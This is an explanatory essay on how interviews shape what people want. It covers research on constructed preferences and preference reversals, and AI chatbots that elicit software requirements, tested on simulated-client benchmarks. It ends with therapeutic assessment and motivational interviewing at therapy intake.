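# Interviews that help people work out what they want, and what happens when AI predicts the answer

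## How asking people what they want can form the answer

Preference elicitation means getting people to state or show what they want. Doctors, lawyers, therapists and market researchers do it, mostly by asking. A machine-learning model with enough data about a person, or about similar people, can now estimate the answer without asking. Whether that estimate can replace asking depends on how answering affects people, which psychologists and economists have argued about since the 1970s.

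A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, or the wish or value that the ranking expresses. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to state or show a preference, such as an interview, a survey, or a choice between two objects. A *prediction* is a model's estimate of what a person would choose or say, made without asking them about it.

Suppose a letting agent asks Marta, who is moving to a new city, what she wants in a flat. "Somewhere quiet," she says. The agent mentions a place at the edge of town with fields on two sides. Marta hesitates, then says she would feel cut off there, but she can't stand hearing the neighbours through the wall. The agent asks whether a solid old building on a busy street would suit her. Marta says it probably would, and adds that she would like to hear some life outside, although she began by asking for quiet.

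Marta may have known all along what she wanted and put it badly. She may have had a preference but not noticed it until she considered the flat by the fields. Or she may have had no preference about street noise until the agent's questions helped her form one. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of the evidence by the psychologist Paul Slovic, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that matches these possibilities fairly well. The first umpire calls the pitches as they are, the way a person recites the multiplication table. The second calls them as he sees them, as if a preference were like a body temperature, which exists but can be misread. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them," which fits the case where a preference forms only when someone asks about it.

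Researchers long assumed that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning is a neutral way to elicit them, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) called an "article of faith" in *Knowing What You Want*. Economic theory makes this idea of a stored preference testable through a condition Slovic calls procedure invariance. If people already have a ranking before they are asked, two equivalent ways of asking must produce the same order.

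Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) give evidence in *Generating Objectives* that people overlook things they already care about. They asked business students to list every objective that mattered in choosing an MBA programme, a decision the students had already made. The students then ticked the objectives they considered relevant on a list of 28. On average, 6.0 of the ticked objectives matched something the student had written down, and 7.6 did not. Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest. This looks like preference discovery, but ticking an item on someone else's list is easy, and the design cannot fully separate objectives the students had forgotten from ones the list suggested to them.

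In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Baruch Fischhoff raised the more radical doubt that people may have no values for an interviewer to find. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) later argued that people do have basic values, but must work out specific preferences from them, using cues from a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. On this view, the interviewer is one of the cues. In 1993, Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic said that designers of surveys that ask people to put a money value on nature should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there," but as architects.

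### A preference reversal, with numbers

The best-known evidence against procedure invariance comes from simple bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary gambles. In one pair the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost exactly the same:

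- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

A further experiment used a roulette wheel and real winnings, and a surviving transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records one student's answers. His safe bet had 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 chance in 36 of losing 100. His long shot had 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 chances in 36 of losing 150. He chose the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot.

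If he has a single stored ranking, and his price for each bet is the number of points he ranks equal to it, then the long shot ranks equal to 550 points and the safe bet to 400. Since he ranks more points above fewer, the long shot must rank above the safe bet. But he chooses the safe bet over the long shot, so a single ranking can't explain both his prices and his choices.

Sarah Lichtenstein, who was interviewing him, showed him how he could lose points this way. She would sell him the long shot for 550, his own price, then swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred. She would then buy back the safe bet for 401, one point more than he asked. She would again hold both bets, plus 149 of his points, and could repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. The student saw the problem at once, but he would not cut his price for the long shot below 400 "just to make myself look rational",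 and he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet. Of the 11 students who went through such interviews, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after the money pump, and two refused. Their answers cannot show whether the nine who changed had found their real preference or made a new one under pressure.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain all the inconsistencies. They assumed that each student truly prefers the safe bet with some probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and slips at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the answers gave values for *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. No probability can give a value above 0.25, so the model does not fit. The inconsistencies also ran mostly in one direction. In the first experiment, 42.5% of responses combined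 a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% did the reverse.

They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number seen. A person who has to name a price starts from the prize and adjusts downward for the risk, usually too little, while a person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Prices averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth for the long shots and 7 cents below for the safe bets.

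Slovic also describes a later experiment he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which identified the source of the reversals more precisely by adding a third option, a sum of cash between a person's two prices. For the student, this might be 475 points. If he takes 475 points over a bet he has just priced at 550, his price and his choice disagree about that one bet, and his ranking need not be circular. About 90% of the reversals were mismatches between pricing and choosing, mostly overpriced long shots, and 10% were circular rankings. "Overpriced" means only that the price was higher than the choice implied, not that the choice was the true preference.

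In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect. They controlled for 13 possible flaws, including the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

People who lack ready-made preferences may still have steady feelings about what they are asked. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) read Fischhoff and Slovic as implying that people lack preferences in the economist's sense, and proposed that people have attitudes instead, meaning likes and dislikes toward things taken one at a time. Separate groups of visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public issues using four different scales, from dollars to ratings of importance, and their average rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. These group averages reveal little about any one visitor, but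 they make it plausible that a person can have a steady feeling about the peregrine falcon and still have no ranking that determines how much saving it is worth compared with a new computer.

### Preferences that settle with experience

Slovic reports that reversals did disappear in some experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and were heavily penalized for inconsistency. This fits the middle view that Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) propose in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, that people build preferences when a kind of decision is new to them and rely on settled ones later. In their example, a first-time parent notices that some baby strollers are heavy but can't tell whether weight is good (stable) or bad (clumsy), while a parent who has pushed a heavy one for two years can.

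Hoeffler and Ariely wanted to watch preferences settle, so they used something nobody had experience of: unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a payment for listening. Some of the 84 students began by reading descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others began by choosing between noises, either in easy pairs, where one option was the same noise for less money, or in hard pairs, which involved a trade-off. Everyone then made 45 choices and rated the noises, and Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the ratings.

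The evidence for the theory is mixed. Total contradictions did not differ significantly in the planned comparisons. They fell over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard pairs. The hard choices may already have settled that group's preferences, but the pattern does not prove this. The results on confidence were clearer. Students who had started with easy pairs were more confident in their choices than those who had faced hard ones, but they were, if anything, less consistent. Interviewers should therefore be aware that a firm answer may indicate a less settled preference, at least with a beginner.

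### What an interview produces, and where a machine can enter

Marta's two minutes with the agent can produce several things. The agent has a record, a line on a form with the words "solid building, lively street". Marta has a formed preference, which she can take to another agent tomorrow. If she tells the agent to make an offer, she has also given her authorisation. The agent also has some understanding of Marta's reasons, perhaps enough to judge whether she would like a flat above a bakery, which neither of them mentioned.

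A form can be correct even if the agent understands nothing, and Marta can leave with a clear preference without giving permission to act on it. These differences matter a good deal in medicine. The review *Clarifying Values* defines values clarification as sorting out what matters to a person in a given health decision, and notes how much its methods overlap with those researchers use to measure preferences. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about the usual model of informed consent, in which the doctor supplies information and the patient decides. If the patient's preference takes shape while the doctor is informing and framing, the doctor is helping to form the preference that is supposed to authorise the treatment. MacLean thought this called for a longer and more interactive conversation, in which the doctor knows what he or she is doing and avoids dominating.

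A machine can ask the questions in such a conversation. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a language model that leads users through a reflective dialogue to help them work out how they want an AI agent to act. Marta would still answer the questions herself, and doing so could still affect what she wants, including for the worse, since giving reasons can sometimes lead to a worse choice.

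When an AI's prediction replaces the interview, the person misses the conversation that can help them work out what they want. A model trained on thousands of tenants might have written "solid building, lively street" before Marta said anything. The agent would have the same line on the form, but Marta would still be asking for quiet.

A machine can also show its guess as a pre-filled answer when it asks a question. The guess may help people, as the list of 28 objectives helped the business students. It may also act as a starting point from which they adjust too little, as the prize in the long shot did. Marta's "yes" would look the same in both cases, and in experiments on choice blindness people have even defended answers they never gave. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat every elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form. If the model later learns from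 Marta's "yes" to a pre-filled answer, it is learning partly from its own suggestion.

### When "accuracy" has a clear meaning

A prediction of what someone wants is accurate when it matches a preference the person already has. This is simple in the case of the parent with the worn-out heavy stroller, who wants a light one. A model that predicts she wants a heavy one is wrong.

The student with the two bets is a harder case. A good model could correctly predict that he will choose the safe bet when asked to choose, and that he will price the long shot higher when asked to price them. But beyond those two responses, there may be no fact about which bet he prefers. Better data would not help, because the data already contain both answers.

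Accurate predictions also do not show that people had a stored ranking, because a formula can match their decisions without resembling how they made them. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a review written for the US Department of Defense, describes two decades of research in which simple weighted sums reproduced expert judgments very well, although the experts said they were using far more complicated methods.

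One reply is to call a prediction accurate if it matches what the person would say after a good interview. This works when every sensible way of asking leads to the same answer. But when two careful interviews would lead to different answers, the choice of interview decides which prediction counts as correct.

Researchers can use practical tests to tell the cases apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply them to the ratings that companies collect to train language models. A genuine preference should hold over time and across equivalent wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person actually chooses. Non-attitudes, as survey researchers call them, are answers that people give because somebody asked. Constructed preferences fall between the two and carry some information but are not very stable. When Ghafouri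 and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained to match the original majority would have scored well on those prompts only because the majority included answers that may not have been preferences at all.

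## Requirements interviews: finding out what a user wants built or bought

Before programmers build software for a client, an analyst usually interviews the stakeholders (the people who will pay for it or use it) about its requirements (what it has to do). Some requirements come from facts about the business. For example, a company with three ski resorts needs a booking system that covers all three. Other requirements express preferences, such as how the booking page should look, or whether staff at one resort should see the rental stock at the others. In a global survey of practice, *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), more than half of the respondents used interviews, and more than half used prototypes, which are early or partial versions that people can look at or try.

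*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes four stages, following a scheme from 1992. The analysts first work out whom to talk to and what to ask. They then hold the interviews and write up the answers. Finally, they combine what different people told them into a single set of requirements. They may have to settle disagreements at this stage, for example if the receptionists at a hair salon want customers to phone and the owner wants them to book online. A fixed list of questions makes the answers easy to compare but leaves little room for surprises, so many analysts prepare a list and depart from it when an answer seems worth pursuing.

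Much of an interviewer's skill lies in asking follow-up questions. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, collected 146 of them from 14 interviews about how people find a flat, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. They sorted the questions into seven kinds, including those used to clarify a vague word, check an answer by repeating it back, or find out what else the person considered. In another kind, which they call preference-seeking, the interviewer suggests a possible preference and the person says yes or no. Human interviewers used this technique, which is close to offering a pre-filled answer, long before machines did.

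### Why people leave needs unsaid

Shen and colleagues give two reasons why stakeholders' preferences stay tacit. People who are good at their work often stop noticing how they do it, and in an interview they can report only what comes to mind. A receptionist who has booked salon appointments for ten years might always leave a gap after a hair colouring and never think to mention it.

Stakeholders also tend to talk about their work rather than software. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a language model that reads interview transcripts and infers tools that the speakers never asked for. For 12 interviews about cybersecurity operations, experts thought an average of 75% of the inferred requirements could save time or automate something useful. This is a modest kind of preference prediction, but the experts were judging usefulness,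 and people sometimes turn down tools that would save them time.

The type of question also affected how many requirements people named when specifying an online grocery shop, according to earlier experiments summarised in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024).

In these cases the need probably exists before the interview, and a better question might uncover it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. Someone asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets a draft in a neutral, formal tone. The draft feels wrong, but when the model asks what tone would be better, the person has no answer. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. Seeing these drafts helps the person realise, several turns later, that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still reveal something personal.

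Prototypes do the same job in software. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) recommends them, especially ones that people can operate, for requirements that stakeholders cannot express or have not yet determined. They help partly because recognising something is easier than recalling it, as the business students found with their list of 28 objectives. But some preferences also concern what happens during use. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a user of the drawing program Excalidraw who asks for a menu that adds connected shapes. Once it works, the user drags the shapes around and asks for the connecting lines to reroute automatically. Across 61 programming tasks, they counted 147 groups of requirements that came up after the opening request. Of these, 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that the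 earlier conversation could not have supplied.

### Chatbots that conduct the interview

Korn and colleagues built LLMREI, a chatbot that runs the whole interview. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and comes in two versions. The short version's three-sentence prompt tells the model to bombard the stakeholder with questions, but to ask only one at a time, or two if they concern the same topic. The long version adds a five-step interview guide based on research into the mistakes human interviewers make. They also trained an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on transcripts of student interviews, but dropped it because it strayed from the purpose of the interview and once switched language without warning.

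The researchers tested the two versions in 33 interviews, 16 with the short prompt and 17 with the long one. The interviewees, mostly computer science students, each read a description of a hair salon or a ski resort and played a stakeholder who wanted software for it. The researchers had drawn up 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort from the same descriptions. The short prompt did better, bringing out 60.94% of the requirements fully and another 12.76% in part. The chatbot's ratings for common interviewing mistakes were close to those for 18 interviews by human beginners, who were students with some training.

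A larger share of the short prompt's questions also introduced new ideas (15.3%, against 10.4% for the long prompt). One question was whether the client would like appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or a way to collect feedback. Korn and colleagues noticed that such suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. In one interview, the chatbot with the long prompt asked a stakeholder to describe, step by step, how a customer would make a booking. The stakeholder wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot wrote the steps itself. The stakeholder was a student with no salon, so we can't tell whether a real owner would have recognised her own wishes in that description or accepted it because she had nothing to compare it with.

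Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a smaller task, writing the next question while a human runs the interview. In their first experiment, they gave the model the conversation leading up to each of 20 questions from interviewers. One group of 64 people rated the model's questions, and another 64 rated the ones the interviewers had asked. The model's questions averaged 0.2 points higher on six-point scales for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a later experiment, they told the model to avoid a common mistake, such as failing to ask about alternatives, and compared its question with one by a human analyst who was avoiding the same mistake. Raters thought the model's question avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%), and they also found its questions clearer, more relevant and more informative.

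That is a good result for the model, but all the competing questions came from a single analyst. Nobody answered any of the questions, so the raters were guessing how much an interviewee would say in reply.

### A simulated client with a list of hidden requirements

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test interviewers without recruiting people. The researchers took detailed descriptions of 101 websites and wrote a short opening request for each, leaving out details that an interview would normally bring out. A request might include searching for stocks and generating reports, but not how the search works or what a report contains. The missing details make up 632 hidden requirements, about six per website.

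A GPT-5 model plays the client. It reveals a hidden requirement only when a question touches on it, and it is instructed to answer any other question by saying politely that it does not care. Jin and colleagues compared this behaviour with that of people in 33 real interviews and found fairly good agreement about when to disclose a requirement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

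They then let seven models conduct the interviews: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 235B. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used almost all of its 20 turns and found 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and found 8%. Letting the models reason before each question made most of the interviews shorter and cut DeepSeek's share to 19%. DeepSeek found nearly half of the requirements about content and about how users interact with the site, but no model found more than 1% of those about visual style.

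In the newer *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a model a structured checklist of topics and a procedure for choosing the next one. GPT-5.1 scored 0.13 without the checklist and 0.69 with the full system, OntoAgent. For style, the score rose from below 0.01 to 0.55, so the near-zero rate mostly reflected models that never asked about style. In the same test, LLMREI's short prompt reached 0.39, and a prompt based on the mistake-avoiding questions of Shen and colleagues reached 0.52.

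An interviewer with this checklist knows roughly what the answer key covers, though. The checklist's top level uses the same three categories as the benchmark's hidden requirements: interaction, content and style. Its finer topics came from other website descriptions in the collection that supplied the test. Six people with software backgrounds also tried OntoAgent, again playing stakeholders for the salon and the ski resort, and rated its effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the next best system.

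The simulated client can state its preferred style as soon as it is asked, because somebody has written it down. A real salon owner may not be able to give a useful answer yet, like the person with the essay, who could not name a tone until several drafts had the wrong one.

### Hiking boots and questions a buyer cannot answer

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) introduces COPREF, a model that simulates a shopper with this difficulty, and COSHOP, a shopping test that uses the model.

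In COPREF, a product has a set of features *F*, such as price and colour. The features of a target item determine what the shopper would prefer, but at turn *t* of the conversation the shopper is aware of only some of these preferences. The preference state *S*ₜ is the subset of *F* covered by the preferences the shopper is aware of. The shopper can answer questions only about features in the preference state, and later judges the recommendations by those features alone.

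Features come in three kinds, which Saracay and colleagues borrow from information economics. A *search feature* is one the shopper can state a preference about when asked. For an *experience feature*, the shopper has to see some options first. For a *credence feature*, the shopper needs technical knowledge. A feature joins the preference state once the agent mentions it in a way that suits its kind:

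| Kind of feature | Question | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | unlocks it | unlocks it | unlocks it |
| Experience | no effect | unlocks it | no effect |
| Credence | no effect | no effect | unlocks it |

Suppose Marta, who has found her flat, now wants hiking boots. Five features matter: price, size, colour, ankle height and the depth of the lugs (the rubber studs on the sole). She starts out knowing her price and size, so her preference state covers two of the five features.

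1. The agent asks what colour she wants and how deep the lugs should be. She says grey, but she has never heard of lugs. The state now covers three features.
2. The agent shows her a low shoe and two boots and points out how high each one comes. She sees that she wants her ankles covered, which makes four.
3. The agent explains that deep lugs grip soft mud and shallow ones suit hard paths. She will be walking in mud, so she wants deep lugs, and the state is complete.

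Suppose the agent recommends five pairs, including the right one. Four of them match Marta's price, size and colour. Two of those four also have the right ankle height, and only one of the two has deep lugs. If the conversation ended after the first step, Marta would be choosing blindly among four pairs, with a 25% chance of picking the right one. Her chance would rise to 50% after the second step and 100% after the third, even though the agent's search was equally good each time.

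To see whether people behave like this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater. In each of ten rounds, a participant got a question about one feature, such as neckline or material, and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for every participant, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features that need explaining.

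The study gives good evidence that questions alone are not enough for many shoppers. It gives weaker evidence that the examples and explanations produced real preferences, because any written answer counted as success. Some participants might have written something the second time without help. Nobody asked them again a week later, so some of the answers could be non-attitudes.

### The drop from 94.3% to 27.6%

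In COSHOP, an agent talks with the simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the agent succeeds only if that item is the target. Saracay and colleagues tested five models on clothes, films and books. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b.

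Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. Part of this drop comes from having to ask at all, so the GPT-5.2 results give a cleaner comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers for whom every feature was a search feature, and 27.7% with shoppers who also needed examples and explanations. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three domains.

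The five models asked many questions and showed many products, but the median number of explanations was zero for each model, even though their instructions summarised the theory of the three kinds of feature. They also tended to describe a product by the features the shopper had already mentioned, so the shopper learned nothing new from the descriptions. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models have replaced most of the five and may explain more.

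Some of the difficulty comes from how the test sorts features. The sweater study asked people which features they needed help with, but COSHOP infers this from purchase histories. As a result, the author's name counts as a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, even though some readers could ask for another novel by a favourite writer without needing an explanation first. Real shoppers would probably be easier to help with such features.

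### The answer key exists before the conversation

The shopper in Saracay and colleagues' study discovers preferences, although they describe it as constructing them. The target is a product that a real customer later bought or rated highly, and it stays the same whatever the agent does, so the shopper only becomes more aware of a preference that was there from the start. ReqElicitGym tests retrieval, which is simpler, because its client already knows every hidden requirement and only needs to be asked the right question. Even in the LLMREI interviews, the answers were set in advance by the description that each student had just read.

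In real interviews, people change their minds and take up ideas they had not considered, and a fixed target leaves out both. Suppose Marta tries the low shoe and decides that she would rather take short walks by the river. COSHOP records a failure even though she leaves with shoes she likes. A salon owner might take up the chatbot's suggestion of a loyalty programme she had never thought of, but ReqElicitGym's client would say that it did not care unless a loyalty programme was on the list.

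The test also omits pressure. No agent can talk these simulated clients into something they did not already want, so a pushy agent does no harm. This matters more when developers use simulated people to train models. In the training scheme of Kim and colleagues, the simulated user has a tree of hidden intentions that runs from vague to specific, and the model earns a point for each one it uncovers. If the user wants a poem about a pet but has not yet realised that it should be a cat, the model earns a point for proposing a cat but nothing for asking what type of pet. The suggestion is harmless in training because the simulated user will only accept a cat, but a person with no particular pet in mind might accept a cat because it came up first.

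Kim and colleagues say that they model how people discover preferences, not how they construct them. They also checked their assumption that people do not reverse intentions they have discovered. In 75 conversations between people and models about a story, poem or essay, they found a genuine reversal in only 4. This supports the assumption for short writing tasks with little at stake. It does not show that the preferences existed beforehand, because if the conversation created a preference from nothing, there would be no earlier one to reverse.

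Newer tests of coding agents look more like real projects, but the requirements are still fixed in advance. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents users with different needs, such as a student who wants the repair explained or a shop owner who cannot install software. Its "evolved requirements" come up during the session, but the researchers write all of them beforehand and the simulated user cannot add any. GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying both the code and the user's requirements in 48% of tasks. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from real conversations between clients and freelancers. Where a client had changed a requirement during the conversation, the researchers kept the final confirmed version. They also left out design work that was hard to judge objectively, which is probably where clients are least sure what they want.

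Fixing what the client wants in advance makes it easier to compare two agents, because there is an answer key and both agents face the same test. To measure whether preferences are constructed along the way, researchers could instead give two random groups of real clients different first drafts and compare what they finally ask for. If the drafts make no lasting difference, the clients probably already had these preferences. If the final requests stay close to whichever draft came first, the draft has helped to create them.

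### Building from a guess

A coding agent can also skip the interview, guess the missing requirements and start building. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this with 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Without any contact with the client, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed all the tests in 6% of tasks. This rose to 49% when it could question a simulated client first, and to 75% when it had the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models they tested, reached 67% after asking questions. Because the requirements were fixed, these figures reflect only missing information, though the amount missing was clearly large.

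*CONTRA* (2026) points out that an unnoticed wrong assumption becomes harder to correct as later work builds on it. It also reports that models often fail to ask necessary questions when left to decide for themselves whether to ask.

Of the 147 later groups of requirements that Feng and colleagues examined, 42 continued in a direction that the user's earlier requests supported. For 16 of these, what the user had already said also settled the exact behaviour, and building it early carried little risk. A prediction could reasonably have replaced a question in those 16 cases, about one in nine of the total. Most of the other groups needed something that only the user could provide.

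Even a correct guess can leave the client worse prepared. It would have left Marta still asking for quiet. A salon owner who gets the booking page she would have chosen may not know why it suits her, and she will need to know that when the salon changes and someone asks her what to do next.

### Reacting to a quick draft

Building quickly also has an advantage over a long interview, since the client soon has something to react to. Drafts now take little effort to produce. In *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), crowdworkers rated how well parts of interfaces generated by a language model met the written requirements, and the median score was eight out of nine. Many people now routinely work from drafts. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) defines the strict form of vibe coding as describing software in ordinary language and accepting or rejecting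 the result mainly by how it behaves. In the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) collected, users objected to or redirected the agent's work in nearly half of turns.

Working in steps seems to help the agent too. Feng and colleagues found that agents, across 12 models, completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported errors. The final requirements were identical in all three conditions, so the gains come from better programming and do not show that users learned anything about what they wanted.

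The experiments by Kim and colleagues are more informative for that. They told two small models to help simulated users discover what they wanted. Llama mainly asked questions that the users could not answer, and in drawing tasks the share of hidden intentions it uncovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options instead, and in creative writing its share rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen to switch between offering several options and refining one, and tried it with the 75 people. The interaction was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 84% of those who used the trained model, 80% of those who used the ordinary model and 72% of those who used the model that only had the instructions. If the three groups were of equal size, the trained model's lead over the ordinary one is one person. The participants' comments are more informative than the ratings. Some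 felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

A draft also limits what people imagine next. Kim and colleagues warn of fixation, in which people struggle to move away from a complete, polished result, and anchoring on the first version probably adds to it. This is a problem for the advice to use realistic prototypes. A working booking page lets a salon owner find out that she hates typing a customer's phone number twice, which a rough sketch would not reveal. But it may also stop her from wondering whether customers should book by text message instead. An agent could first show her two or three rough versions that differ in important ways, then build a realistic version of the one she chooses.

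## Therapy intake: when the first assessment is part of the treatment

During intake, a patient's first appointments with a mental health service, staff need to find out what symptoms the person has, whether there is a risk of suicide, and whether the service is the right one. They may also help the person say what he or she wants to change, which is often harder. A patient can't try out life without panic attacks in advance, the way a salon owner can try out a draft booking page.

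Many services concentrate on symptoms. *Social phobia and evasiveness* (Hovmand, Reinholt and colleagues, 2023) describes Danish clinics where new patients have a diagnostic interview with a doctor or psychologist, and about one in ten gets further tests. Patients then wait for group therapy without seeing a therapist. Hovmand and colleagues cite data suggesting that up to 80% of patients are ambivalent about therapy when they start and not yet ready to work towards its goals.

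### Starting with the client's own questions

The psychologist Stephen Finn and his colleagues developed Therapeutic Assessment, which turns psychological testing into a short treatment, usually two to five sessions long. *A Systematic Research Review of Collaborative Assessment Methods* (Aschieri, van Emmerik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the example of a 28-year-old man, referred to as Ain, who asked for help after his girlfriend left him.

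The assessor begins by asking what Ain wants to find out. Ain says he doesn't really know, but he feels that something is wrong with him. With some encouragement he mentions a sexual problem, and when the assessor asks when it began, he says it got worse after he left home to live with Meghan. They can then work on the question of why the problem developed after he moved out. The assessor also asks for background on the client's questions and about any bad experiences with earlier tests.

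The assessor then chooses tests to suit the client's questions. Ain takes a long true-or-false personality questionnaire and the Rorschach inkblot test. The assessor goes through the results with him and asks about particular answers. Ain marked "My sex life is satisfactory" as false, and explains that it became less satisfactory the more he felt pressed to keep up an adult relationship. His scores suggest a lot of anxiety, and the assessor asks whether that fits his experience. At the end, the assessor answers the client's opening questions as far as the results allow, and they discuss what to do next.

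The questionnaire alone would have picked up Ain's anxiety, and a model might have predicted it from less information, but his question about leaving home came up in the conversation. The assessor also suggested that Ain felt shame, that his anxiety had turned into hopelessness, and that as a boy he had kept his problems to himself to spare his mother. Ain agreed each time, but it is hard to tell how much of this was his own view. The suggestions resemble the preference-seeking questions that software analysts ask, and a yes to them is just as hard to interpret.

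### Why the client is supposed to give the reasons

Motivational interviewing, a counselling style that William Miller first developed for problem drinkers, is based on the idea that the client should do the talking. A heavy drinker usually has reasons to stop and reasons to carry on. If the counsellor argues for stopping, the client tends to reply with the reasons for carrying on. The counsellor therefore asks open questions and reflects the answers back, so that the client voices the reasons for change. According to the theory, people find their own arguments more persuasive than a counsellor's.

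An interview like this is meant to change what the client wants, usually in a direction the counsellor has in mind. That change is the treatment, though a market researcher would regard it as measurement error.

A small experiment by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) is often cited in support. *Unresolved Questions Concerning the Effectiveness of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Lilienfeld, Garb and Wood, 2011) recounts how drinkers had a two-hour evaluation that included a blood sample and cognitive tests. A week later, one group discussed the results with a counsellor who confronted them with the evidence and gave direct advice, another group saw an empathic counsellor who stayed close to motivational interviewing, and a third group waited. Both groups that discussed their results cut down their drinking compared with the group that waited.

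Miller and colleagues found no overall difference in drinking between the two styles, but the more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. Lilienfeld and colleagues report more strongly that the confrontational style led to worse drinking outcomes after a year, but counsellors may have confronted the most resistant drinkers hardest. The experiment had only 42 people in three groups, so it gives only limited reason not to argue with clients. It gives little support to the more specific claim that voicing the reasons is what helps, because the empathic counsellors differed from the others in several ways.

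### Seventeen studies, and what they measured

There is more evidence on testing with feedback. *Meta-Analysis of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Poston and Hanson, 2010) pooled 17 studies with 1,496 participants. Overall, the treatment groups did better than the comparison groups by 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which means that about 66% of people in the treatment groups did better than the comparison groups' average. Poston and Hanson concluded that testing can be a small treatment in its own right if the client gets personal feedback and takes an active part.

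Only seven of the studies, with 395 participants, involved clients of a therapy or counselling service. The others involved groups such as students choosing careers, couples, and drinkers from the general population. The largest effect, a *d* of 1.12 for the treatment process (for example, how well client and therapist work together), comes from just two studies with 68 people in total.

Lilienfeld and colleagues object to both. In one, the therapists also explored a recurring conflict in the client's relationships, a psychotherapy technique partly intended to strengthen the bond with the therapist. In the other, a study of career counselling, Poston and Hanson counted the two significant results and left out five nonsignificant ones. Including all seven would lower that study's average from 1.39 to about 0.70.

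Lilienfeld and colleagues counted 17 omitted results from five studies. Hanson and Poston recalculated the overall effect in a published reply and got 0.40, so the omissions made little difference to the main figure.

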